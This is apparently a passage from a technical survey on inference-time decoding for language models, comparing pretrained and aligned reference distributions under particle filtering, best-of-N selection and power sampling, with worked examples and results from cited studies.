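One of their side experiments varied the sampling temperature of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 0.4 to 1.4, with 1 to 32 particles and a fixed reward model. The weights don't depend on the temperature, so this amounts to testing priors of different sharpness. Accuracy hardly varied between temperatures of 0.4 and 1.0, whatever the number of particles. A temperature of 0.4 applies an exponent of 2.5 to each token's probability, as in the running example, so sharpening the prior that much did little visible harm.

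This is the best evidence that an overconfident reference may matter less in practice than expected from the arithmetic, at least when the goal is a single correct answer to a mathematics problem, but it is limited. The test used 100 problems, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The model was already aligned, and the experiment only sharpened or flattened its distribution further. Changing the temperature also preserves the ranking of next tokens, whereas reinforcement learning can change it. High accuracy also doesn't show that the probabilities are right, because a decoder can pick the correct answer while giving it far too much probability.

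### Overconfident scores and early collapse

Particle filters for reasoning often collapse within a few steps, leaving nearly all the particles descended from one or two partial solutions. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace this to the reward model in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*. For 128 MATH500 problems, they cut solutions off at 1,000 tokens and compared the reward model's score with the share of sampled completions that were correct. The scores were consistently too high, and a weaker reward model was even more overconfident.

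Scores from an overconfident reference make the weights too uneven before anyone can tell which solution will succeed. In an example from the paper, four particles have weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The effective sample size (ESS) is 1.08, and resampling will probably replace all four with copies of the first. Across runs on AIME 2025, a higher ESS was associated with a higher success rate.

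Their remedy, Entropic Particle Filtering, flattens the resampling weights when the ESS falls below half the number of particles. It applies a temperature of

(N/ESS) · (1 − t/T),

but never less than 1, where T is the total number of steps. With 16 particles, an ESS of 4 and a quarter of the steps done, the temperature is 3, and a preference of 8 to 1 between two particles shrinks to 2 to 1. The researchers used the method only in the first half of each solution. They also replaced independent resampling draws with evenly spaced ones, which lose fewer good particles by chance.

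The table compares it with standard particle filtering. The figures are percentages of problems solved, averaged over five runs and over budgets of 2 to 32 particles.

| Reference model | AIME 2024, standard | AIME 2024, entropic | AIME 2025, standard | AIME 2025, entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 9.0 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.6 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 25.1 |
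| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.2 | 11.4 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4 | 25.0 | 18.6 | 20.8 |

The method helped in six of the eight comparisons and did slightly worse in the other two. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The method also beat standard particle filtering with the weaker reward model, which supports the diagnosis.

These results concern overconfident reward models and shouldn't be read as evidence about overconfident reference models. Both faults reduce variety, but they have opposite effects on the weights. An overconfident reward model lowers the ESS by making the weights too uneven, whereas an overconfident reference makes the particles themselves too similar, which raised the ESS from 40% to 71% in the running example.

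Flattening the weights does not help here either. An ESS of 71% would not trigger it. If something else did, reducing the likelihood of C from 8 to 2 would lower its posterior under the overconfident prior from 7% to 2%, further from the calibrated 47%. Flattening protects unusual particles that already exist, but an overconfident reference fails to produce them. An extension of the method samples and scores one further step before resampling, but that step would also mostly be the continuation that the reference already prefers.

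### Separating the two causes

The two kinds of overconfidence are partly linked, because a reward model's calibration depends on which language model finishes the solution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) defines the success probability of a partial solution as the chance that the language model in use will complete it correctly. The same score can therefore be accurate for one model and far too high for another.

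In the running example, suppose C is the right answer to a prompt. A scorer trained on the pretrained model's completions should give the text before the answer a score of 0.10. The overconfident model completes that text correctly only about 1% of the time, so the score is now about ten times too high, although only the reference has changed. On prompts where A is right, the score is too low, at 0.60 against a success rate of 0.84. Averaged over all such prompts, the overconfident model is right more often than the pretrained one, so this mismatch alone could not explain scores that are too high overall. It could still distort the comparison between particles on prompts where the less likely answer is right.

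Ma and colleagues correct the reward model's scores separately for each language model. They let the language model finish many partial solutions, record how often it succeeds, and train a correction that maps the reward model's internal state to a distribution over success probabilities. This substantially improved calibration for reward models that already ranked solutions well. In SMC terms, it brings the score closer to the ideal twist for that reference. The correction does not change the reference, and they tested it with best-of-N, not SMC.

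None of these experiments separates the effects of an overconfident reference from those of an overconfident reward model. Puri and colleagues varied the sharpness of the reference with one reward model, and Giannone and colleagues changed the reward model with an aligned reference in place. Separating the effects would require testing a pretrained and an aligned version of the same model, each with raw scores and with scores corrected for that version. The ESS alone would not be enough, since it can rise when the reference gets worse. The experiment would also have to count the distinct answers among the particles before the first resampling, when the reward model has not yet influenced them.

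## How an overconfident reference changes best-of-N selection

Because best-of-N selects by reward alone, an overconfident reference can affect only which responses are available to choose from.

### Ranks instead of reward values

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the output. Let F(x) be the probability that a draw from the reference scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses tie, best-of-N returns x with probability

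F(x)^N − F⁻(x)^N,

because every draw must score no higher than x, and at least one must be x itself. Only the order of the rewards matters. Doubling every reward leaves the output of best-of-N unchanged, but it has the same effect on the reward-tilted distribution as halving β.

When every single response is unlikely, the formula is close to

p_ref(x) · N · F(x)^(N−1),

which is a reward-tilted distribution with log F(x) as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). Best-of-N therefore tilts the reference by each response's percentile among the reference's own responses. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, use a similar approximation, p_ref(x) exp(λ_N F(x)), where λ_N grows roughly in proportion to N when N is large.

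The same formula gives the KL divergence from the reference as log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log F(x) over the selected responses. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.84 nats for 16 draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound, although many papers quote it as the exact divergence. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The gap is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two draws from the reference are identical. An overconfident reference produces identical draws more often, which makes the formula less reliable.

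### Sixteen draws in the running example

If C is the right answer to a prompt and the checker passes only C, 16 draws include at least one C with probability 81% when they come from the pretrained model and 14% when they come from the overconfident one. The decoder needs 29 draws from the pretrained model, or 313 from the overconfident one, for a 95% chance of at least one C. On average, 16 draws from the overconfident model contain 13.5 copies of A, 2.4 of B and 0.15 of C, so most of the extra computation produces repeats of A.

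If each answer has only one wording, best-of-16 moves the pretrained model by 1.42 nats and the overconfident one by 0.26. The standard formula gives 1.84 for both. Counting ties as half, the selected response beats a single draw from the same reference 86% of the time for the pretrained model and 57% for the overconfident one. Beirami and colleagues show that this win rate can't exceed N/(N + 1), or 94% here.

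These figures are for a prompt chosen to suit the pretrained model. The next table covers the whole group of prompts, where A is right on 60%, B on 30% and C on 10%. It gives the probability that a perfect checker finds a right answer among N draws. The middle column assumes that only 20% of the pretrained model's responses are usable, as in the argument for an aligned reference.

| Draws | Pretrained model | Pretrained model, 20% usable | Overconfident model |
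|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.092 | 0.551 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.314 | 0.746 |
| 16 | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.891 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.946 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.991 |

The pretrained model is slightly ahead at two draws if all its responses are usable, but it needs 43 draws to catch up with the chat model if only 20% of them are. With a small budget, the choice of reference therefore depends more on whether the pretrained model attempts the task than on how well calibrated it is.

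### Coverage is not calibration

Best-of-N needs a reference with coverage, meaning enough probability on good responses for some to be sampled. If the good responses have total probability p, it takes an average of 1/p draws to get one. For answer C, that is 10 draws from the pretrained model and 105 from the overconfident one.

A model can have good coverage without being calibrated. One that gave A, B and C a third each would be badly underconfident about A, yet a perfect checker would find a right answer among 16 draws 99.8% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the calibrated model. A calibrated model can also have poor coverage. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers and is right once in 1,000 draws, it is perfectly calibrated but needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of a right answer.

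Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage for whole distributions. Let π be the distribution of a policy that does the task well. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response x drawn from π has

π(x)/p_ref(x) ≥ N,

in other words, the share of good responses that the reference makes at least N times too rare. They prove that a small share is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to match π with a number of draws proportional to N. If π has the calibrated probabilities of the running example, the overconfident model makes A slightly too common, B twice too rare and C 10.5 times too rare. The share is therefore 10% at N = 10 and zero at N = 11.

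Log-loss minimises the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(x)/p_ref(x)), while the coverage profile describes the upper tail of that log-ratio, and the two can differ sharply. Suppose π gives a certain response once in a thousand draws and the model never produces it. The divergence is infinite, but the model misses only 0.1% of the good responses. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted pass@N better at large N.

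Calibration is therefore a weaker reason to use p0 for best-of-N than for a method that tries to sample from a posterior. In best-of-N, a pretrained model is useful because its responses are varied, whether or not its probabilities are calibrated.

### When the reward model makes mistakes

A perfect checker makes more draws harmless. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyses what happens when the decoder has only an imperfect reward model. It measures coverage by a single coefficient,

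C = Σ π(x)²/p_ref(x),

which is 1/p_ref(x) if π always gives the response x. The reward model's error ε is the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true reward, averaged over responses from the reference. With N draws, the expected true reward of best-of-N falls short of π's by at most about

C/N + ε√N,

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. The first term shrinks as good responses turn up. The second grows because more draws reach further into the tail of the reference, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong and a single overrated response is enough to win. The best N grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), and the bound on the shortfall is then proportional to (Cε²)^(1/3).

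How much an overconfident reference loosens this bound depends on where the reward model errs. Suppose that C is the best answer and that the errors are equally large on all responses. Replacing the pretrained model with the overconfident one multiplies the coverage coefficient by 10.5 and leaves ε unchanged, so the best N becomes 4.8 times as large and the bound 2.2 times as large. If the reward model is wrong only about C, however, the replacement also divides ε² by 10.5. The bound then stays the same, but the best N becomes 10.5 times as large, so overconfidence only increases the computation needed.

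The paper's alternative to best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential tilt with a linear one. Its target is

p_ref(x) · max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β),

with λ set so that the probabilities sum to 1. The decoder estimates λ from a set of draws, then goes through candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its factor in the target. Since the factor is at most about the largest reward divided by β, no response can become arbitrarily more likely than under the reference. Once N is large enough, further draws no longer weaken the guarantee, which matches the best that any method can achieve up to a constant.

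The researchers tested both methods with four small language models, four reward models and up to 8,192 draws. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-N reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model for that task, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant, and the quality of the reward model mattered far more than the choice of method.

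Pessimism guards against rare responses with high scores, and C is rare under the overconfident reference, so pessimism does not correct the overconfidence. With β = 0.25 and a reward of 1 for C and 0 for the others, the pessimistic target assigns C a probability of 46% with the pretrained reference and 5% with the overconfident one.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring the reward model by squared error, because rescaling the scores changes that error but not the output of best-of-N, and because preference data contain only comparisons. Instead, they measure how often the reward model misjudges which of two responses from the reference is better, and they judge the decoder by its win rate. By these measures, best-of-N is optimal when N is well chosen. Too large an N still does harm, and they propose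 a variant that penalises responses that are unlikely under the reference. In both analyses, the number of draws needed depends on coverage, so their disagreement doesn't affect the argument about the reference.

### Pass@k before and after training

The best-known evidence that training reduces coverage comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, the paper compares pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained with RLVR but without SFT. The RLVR models did better on a single attempt, but the pretrained models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems at 128 attempts.

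Some of those successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems for the pretrained model and 23 of 25 for the RL model. The test conditions did not favour the pretrained models, since they received no worked examples and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes output less varied.

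The loss of coverage grew during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Raising the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the pretrained model's helped only slightly. This agrees with the evidence that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen the pretrained model's distribution. It also suggests that a decoder cannot recover the lost coverage just by sampling at a higher temperature.

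The result does not apply to every kind of post-training. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, beat its pretrained starting point at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can also extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model. In the AIME tests described earlier, sampling preserved coverage at 256 attempts when it used an RL model's tokens only where that model and the pretrained model had different top choices. Yue and colleagues' experiments on code and images started from already instruction-tuned models, and none of their comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF or DPO.

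Reinforcement learning can reduce coverage even of the responses with the highest reward. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 0.9, 0 and 1, and the model starts from the pretrained probabilities, so the average reward is 0.64. Gradient ascent changes each answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its reward's difference from the average (reward minus average). This product is 0.156 for A, −0.192 for B and 0.036 for C. A's logit rises more than four times as fast as C's, and C's probability falls slightly at the first step even though C has the highest reward.

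Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can make the best response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. In their example, the base model needs at most six draws on average to produce that response. The collapse happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the base model. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the highest reward, and a weak penalty does not prevent the collapse. Their remedy is to periodically reset the penalty's reference to the latest model, so that each stage can use a strong penalty. The example is artificial, but it shows that a good pretrained model and a KL penalty do not guarantee good coverage after training.

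Supervised training can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) fine-tuned a model on MATH with ordinary log-loss and found that pass@N at large N fell as training made more passes through the data. The model had become highly confident in answers that were only sometimes right, so repeated sampling kept returning the same mistakes. To fix this, the paper limits the model's confidence during training.

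### Training and prompting for many draws

A developer who knows that best-of-N will follow can train for it. Chow and colleagues do this by maximising the reward of the selected response instead of a single draw. With a right-or-wrong reward and a failure rate of f on a problem, their method weights correct responses by

N f^(N−1)/(1 − f^N).

With N = 32, the weight is about 85 if the model fails 99% of the time and nearly zero if it fails half the time. Training therefore stops pushing the model towards answers that 32 draws would almost certainly contain. On MATH, their methods raised Gemma 2B's pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0% and its best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. The large gap between the two measures shows how often the verifier chose a wrong response when a correct one was available.

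*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary RLHF is suboptimal if the deployed system will use best-of-N, and that RLHF with a suitably transformed reward is optimal. Its practical method converts each reward to its percentile among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, applies a function chosen for the decoder, and then runs RLHF as usual. The paper calls this conversion "calibration", but it doesn't make probabilities match frequencies. On helpfulness and summarisation, the method improved best-of-N win rates by 3% to 8% over other RLHF methods.

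Users of a finished model can vary the prompt instead. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 100 programs from GPT-4o-mini for each task in the MBPP benchmark. Adding varied problem-solving instructions to the prompt raised pass@100 from 0.821 to 0.899. Varied roles, such as "mentor", raised it only to 0.826, and irrelevant text lowered it to 0.816. They suggest that post-training may cause responses to a fixed prompt to cluster, but they did not test a pretrained model. The gain shows that an aligned model can produce useful alternatives that sampling from a fixed prompt rarely produces. For a decoder, varying the prompt replaces the reference with a mixture of the model's distributions under different prompts.

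### When lost variety costs little

An aligned reference can still give a better best-of-N result if its average response is better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses rewards that follow a normal distribution among the reference's responses. In that case, the expected gap between the best of N draws and the average, measured in standard deviations, grows no faster than √(2 log N). The gap is about 1.8 standard deviations for 16 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

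Suppose alignment raises the average reward by one of the pretrained model's standard deviations and halves the spread. With a perfect reward model, best-of-N selects a better response from the aligned model up to about 27 draws, and from the pretrained model after that. If alignment halved the spread without raising the average, the aligned model would need about 3,000 draws to match 16 from the pretrained model.

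Lost variety also matters less when the decoder can't recognise a good response. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 solutions by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each MATH-500 problem. At least one solution was correct on 88% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer gave only 45% accuracy and improved little after about 64 draws. More draws make the model's most likely answer more certain to win the vote, even when it is wrong. In the running example, voting would eventually choose A under either reference and be right 60% of the time, but the overconfident reference would need fewer draws.

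According to Bay and Yearick, a learned reward model falls between a majority vote and a perfect checker. The better it is at recognising correct answers, the more a decoder gains from varied candidates. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results do not show whether pretrained models reach the same limits later.

Finally, a less varied reference produces fewer strange responses that a flawed reward model could overrate. Suppose the pretrained model has a one in a thousand chance of producing a nonsensical response that the reward model scores above everything else. Raising probabilities to the power 2.5 reduces that chance to about one in ten million. For a 95% chance of drawing C, the decoder needs 29 draws from the pretrained model, with a 2.9% risk that they include the nonsensical response. It needs 313 draws from the overconfident model, but the risk is only about 0.003%.

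This advantage disappears if alignment made the overrated responses common. Preference training raises the probability of responses that its reward model scored highly, including those it overrated, and the decoder's reward model may well overrate the same ones. An aligned reference then produces more of the responses that the decoder overrates, such as long, confident answers that are wrong, and fewer alternatives.

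## Whether practical decoders sample from the posterior at all

The case for a calibrated prior assumes that the decoder gets close to its target distribution. If it remains far from the target, faults in the prior may matter less than calculated. Power sampling is a good test of this assumption because its target is the reference model's distribution raised to a power γ, so errors in a reward model can't affect the result.

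### Power sampling with particles

The original sampler by Karan and Du revises a single text again and again, which makes it slow. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, pursue the same target with SMC. They run 64 particles with γ = 4, and each particle draws its next token at a temperature of 1/4. The algorithm then multiplies the particle's weight by

Σ p(v)⁴,

where p(v) is the model's probability for token v and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The factor is about 0.96 where the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, and 0.125 where it gives two tokens 0.5 each. It is the same whichever token the particle drew, and Azizi and colleagues prove that no other proposal based only on the text so far has this property.

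The weights still become uneven, because some particles pass through more uncertain text than others. To delay this, the algorithm raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. Every 64 tokens, it resamples if the ESS has fallen below 32. At the end, it returns one particle, chosen with probability proportional to its weight.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% with Power-SMC, about one percentage point more than with the original power sampler. Power-SMC took 1.6 times as long as plain sampling, while the original took 28 times as long. Across four models and four benchmarks, Power-SMC was the most accurate training-free method in 13 of 16 cases.

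Azizi and colleagues also found that the two power samplers had nearly identical pass@k curves, which they take to confirm that both target the same distribution. This is weak evidence, because two methods that only search for probable text could also produce matching curves.

### How close the samplers get

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tracked 64 particles in a Power-SMC run at γ = 4. The ESS fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end of generation the particles shared only six distinct prefixes. Small differences in certainty are enough to cause this. If one particle's per-token weight factor is on average 14% smaller than another's, their weights differ by a factor of about 15,000 after 64 tokens.

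Azizi and colleagues report a milder collapse. At the first check, their ESS averaged 27.5 with the gradual exponent and 14.5 without it. Talwar and colleagues describe the sampler without the gradual exponent, so their 8 is better compared with 14.5.

A sampler that reaches its target distribution should return more probable text as γ rises. On one MATH500 problem, Talwar and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of Power-SMC's samples stayed in nearly the same narrow range at γ = 1.5, 2 and 4.

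The original sampler has a different weakness. Talwar and colleagues ran it for 400 steps and found that at high γ it accepted almost only revisions that made the text more probable, and then got stuck. Karan and Du had themselves warned that such methods can need an exponential number of steps. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, identify one cause, which is that each revision starts at a random position and so seldom changes an early choice. If the first 20 tokens of a 1,000-token solution determine its approach, there is only an 18% chance that at least one of ten revisions of the finished text will start early enough to change it.

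*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a third sampler, which adjusts each candidate token's probability to account for what might follow it. The algorithm samples several continuations and averages their probabilities raised to the power γ − 1. The correction becomes exact as the number of continuations grows, but with γ = 4, a continuation that is more probable by 10 nats counts about 10¹³ times as much. Talwar and colleagues point out that the terms in this average differ by hundreds of nats, so the most probable sampled continuation effectively determines the average.

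These failures need not carry over to every reward-tilted target. If the particles come from the reference and the reward has a range of 5β, the weights of two complete responses differ by at most a factor of 148, regardless of length. Power sampling puts no such limit on the weights. Zhao and colleagues used bounds to show that SMC with learned twists can get close to its target on short texts from small models.

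### Simple selection as a substitute

Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with two simpler methods. Ordinary best-of-N draws complete responses at temperature 0.25 and returns the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Resampled best-of-N extends 16 responses at once and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a fine-tuned model in the last row.

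| Method | MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 | 28.6 | 35.9 | 29.1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 36.5 | 28.7 |
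| Resampled best-of-N | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 | 32.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 | collapsed | 41.0 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, the resampled version comes within one point of Power-SMC for all three models. On the pretrained model, ordinary best-of-N also recovers most of the gain over plain sampling, but so does a low temperature alone. Relative to low-temperature sampling, best-of-N recovers about half of Power-SMC's gain on the pretrained model and on Phi, and all of it on the instruct model. Repeatedly pruning towards probable text therefore seems to produce most of the gain in mathematics, and the exact weights add little. On GPQA, Power-SMC hardly differs from low-temperature sampling, and the resampled version does worse than both.

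Other comparisons favour the samplers more. Azizi and colleagues found that Power-SMC beat best-of-64 in all six of their tests, with 71.5% against 67.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. Zhou and colleagues improved the original sampler by starting revisions where the model's uncertainty jumps, and gave best-of-N at least as many tokens. Their sampler scored 78.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 75.7% and 74.4% for two versions of best-of-N, and it won 11 of 12 such comparisons. However, it also returned more probable text than the original sampler, as a better search would, and its accuracy hardly changed with γ above 2. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the exact target matters.

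In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) separate the quality of the particles from the rule that picks one. They replaced Power-SMC's resampling step, which makes all weights equal, with one that limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights to about 5.8. This leaves the target unchanged. In 13 of 15 settings with 32 particles and γ = 2, the new step made it more likely that at least one particle had the right answer. But when the algorithm picked its final response by weight, accuracy rose in only seven settings and fell in six.

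Taking a majority vote over the distinct responses matched or beat drawing one by weight in 28 of 30 comparisons. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the weights did not favour correct responses on these benchmarks. They describe the vote's result as a consensus estimate rather than a sample from the power distribution, so their most accurate method is not meant to sample from the target.

### Training a model to follow the target

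When a sampler approximates the power distribution poorly, its results don't show whether that distribution is a good target. To test the target, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned each model towards it with a method they call Power-RLOO. They used the KL-penalised objective from RLHF and set the reward to β(γ − 1) log p_ref(x), the term that SLOP adds to an ordinary reward. With this reward, the optimum is the power distribution. Training began from the model sampled at a temperature of 1/γ, so the added weights had to learn only the correction for future tokens.

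The training loss equals the KL divergence from the target minus log Z. Since Z is unknown, a falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the target, but not how close it is. The fine-tuned model's samples did become more probable as γ increased, though, unlike Power-SMC's.

The closer match helped only some models. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the best score on both benchmarks. Phi scored about two points higher on MATH500 than with low-temperature sampling but three points lower than with Power-SMC, and its GPQA score did not improve. The pretrained Qwen model collapsed to very short responses, so Talwar and colleagues report no score for it.

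The power target itself can cause this collapse. Suppose a model gives a bare answer 1% of the time, always in the same words. The rest of the time, it writes one of a million equally likely worked solutions. Plain sampling returns a worked solution 99% of the time, but raising every response's probability to the fourth power makes the bare answer about ten billion times as likely as all the worked solutions together. Power-SMC and best-of-N avoid this because they do not reach the target. In the terms used by Korbak and colleagues, the power target is a bad choice of model, and bad inference hides the problem.

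### Implications for the choice of reference

The table also shows how plain sampling from the aligned model compares with the best sampler on the pretrained one, though this was not Talwar and colleagues' aim. A single plain sample from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is right on 73.1% of MATH500 problems, while the best method on the pretrained version reaches 70.6%. On GPQA, the figures are 35.9% and 32.2%. For anyone who has both models and only wants a correct answer, switching to the aligned one raised accuracy more than the best sampler did, with far less computation.

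The size of this advantage depends on the set-up. Ahmadi and colleagues report 74.2% on MATH500 for the same pretrained model with Power-SMC at γ = 2, and 76.6% when the answer is chosen by majority vote instead of drawn by weight. Plain sampling from that model scores from 35.9% to 50.8% across these four studies, so prompts and length limits matter. The instruct model may also have trained on similar mathematics problems, in which case its lead reflects that extra training as well as alignment.

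Talwar and colleagues argue that sharpening needs a reference with a strong prior over length, like the one chat training provides. This is a good reason not to raise a pretrained model's probabilities to a high power. It is a weaker objection to using the pretrained model as the prior at γ = 1, where the worked solutions in the example keep their 99%.

The evidence is also narrow, covering three small models, with only one pair of a pretrained model and its aligned version, and two benchmarks scored mainly on accuracy. The benchmarks have 500 and 198 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives standard errors of about 2 and 3.5 points, and some of the differences between methods could be due to chance. The experiments do not test whether either model's probabilities are right.

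### Picking an answer and estimating a distribution

When the goal is one good answer, failing to sample from the target distribution may do no harm. The decoder in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) samples several lines of reasoning and writes one answer that all of them support, using an approximation at each token. Adding SMC with eight particles to correct the approximation changed little. On the 62 programming problems where both versions produced usable code, they wrote identical programs for 41 and programs with the same logic for the other 21.

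Measuring confidence by the share of samples that give a particular answer is more demanding. Semantic calibration concerns independent draws from the model, whereas the particles in one SMC run share ancestors. If six surviving lineages are equivalent to about six independent samples, the estimated share for an answer with a true probability of 60% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for 64 independent samples.

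Even a perfect power sampler would give misleading answer shares. In the running example, suppose the pretrained model has 100 equally likely ways of writing A and only one each for B and C. Squaring each response's probability gives B a share of 87% and A a share of 3%, although A is right 60% of the time. Arzhantsev and colleagues object to power sampling because it makes different derivations of the same answer compete with each other in this way. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-1.7B, power sampling scored 76.2%, compared with 80.6% for plain sampling and 92.0% for a majority vote over 32 responses.

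Without the exponent, even perfect sampling would give shares only as well calibrated as the reference. None of these studies compares such shares with observed frequencies for both a pretrained and an aligned reference, so the calibration argument is untested in the setting where it should matter most.

Diversity within a population also depends on good sampling. Azizi and colleagues tested pass@k with independent samples, and Power-SMC reached about 98% at 16 attempts. Talwar and colleagues took their attempts from the particles of a single run, because independent runs would have taken too much compute, and found poor pass@k. The models differ, but shared ancestry among the particles would produce such a gap on its own. Several separate runs are therefore a better source of varied candidates than many particles from one run. But separate runs do not bring the sampler closer to its target.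 Lew and colleagues note that this requires more particles per run.

For constrained generation, there is evidence that getting closer to the posterior helps. Loula and colleagues measured how well each of their methods approximated its target and found that methods with better approximations were generally more accurate. Correcting the weights improved both approximation and accuracy, with the largest gains on database queries. On molecules, resampling also increased diversity. Their likelihoods include checks of grammar and meaning, so the posterior contains information about correctness that the prior raised to a power lacks.

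The difference between selection and estimation is clearest when estimating rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability. A search can succeed by producing a single harmful response, but an estimate must also weight that response correctly.

A sampler can give accurate estimates when it keeps track of its weights. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution and reweights the results, to estimate how often a model gives harmful responses. For most queries in the StrongREJECT benchmark, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) draws only from the original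 model and shifts the sampling budget towards partial texts that seem likely to lead to the rare event. It reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses SMC to reach a rare event through a series of less severe ones and multiplies the conditional probabilities of the stages. If each stage keeps the most severe tenth of the samples, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event. Small sampling errors multiply too, so overestimating each stage's probability by 20% makes the final estimate three times too high.

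The right reference for such an estimate depends on the question. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses "base model" for whichever fixed model it is studying, and notes that this need not be a pretrained one. If the question is how often a deployed chat model will do something harmful, the aligned model is the correct reference by definition, however overconfident it is. In the running example, the overconfident model will say C 0.95% of the time, although C is true 10% of the time.
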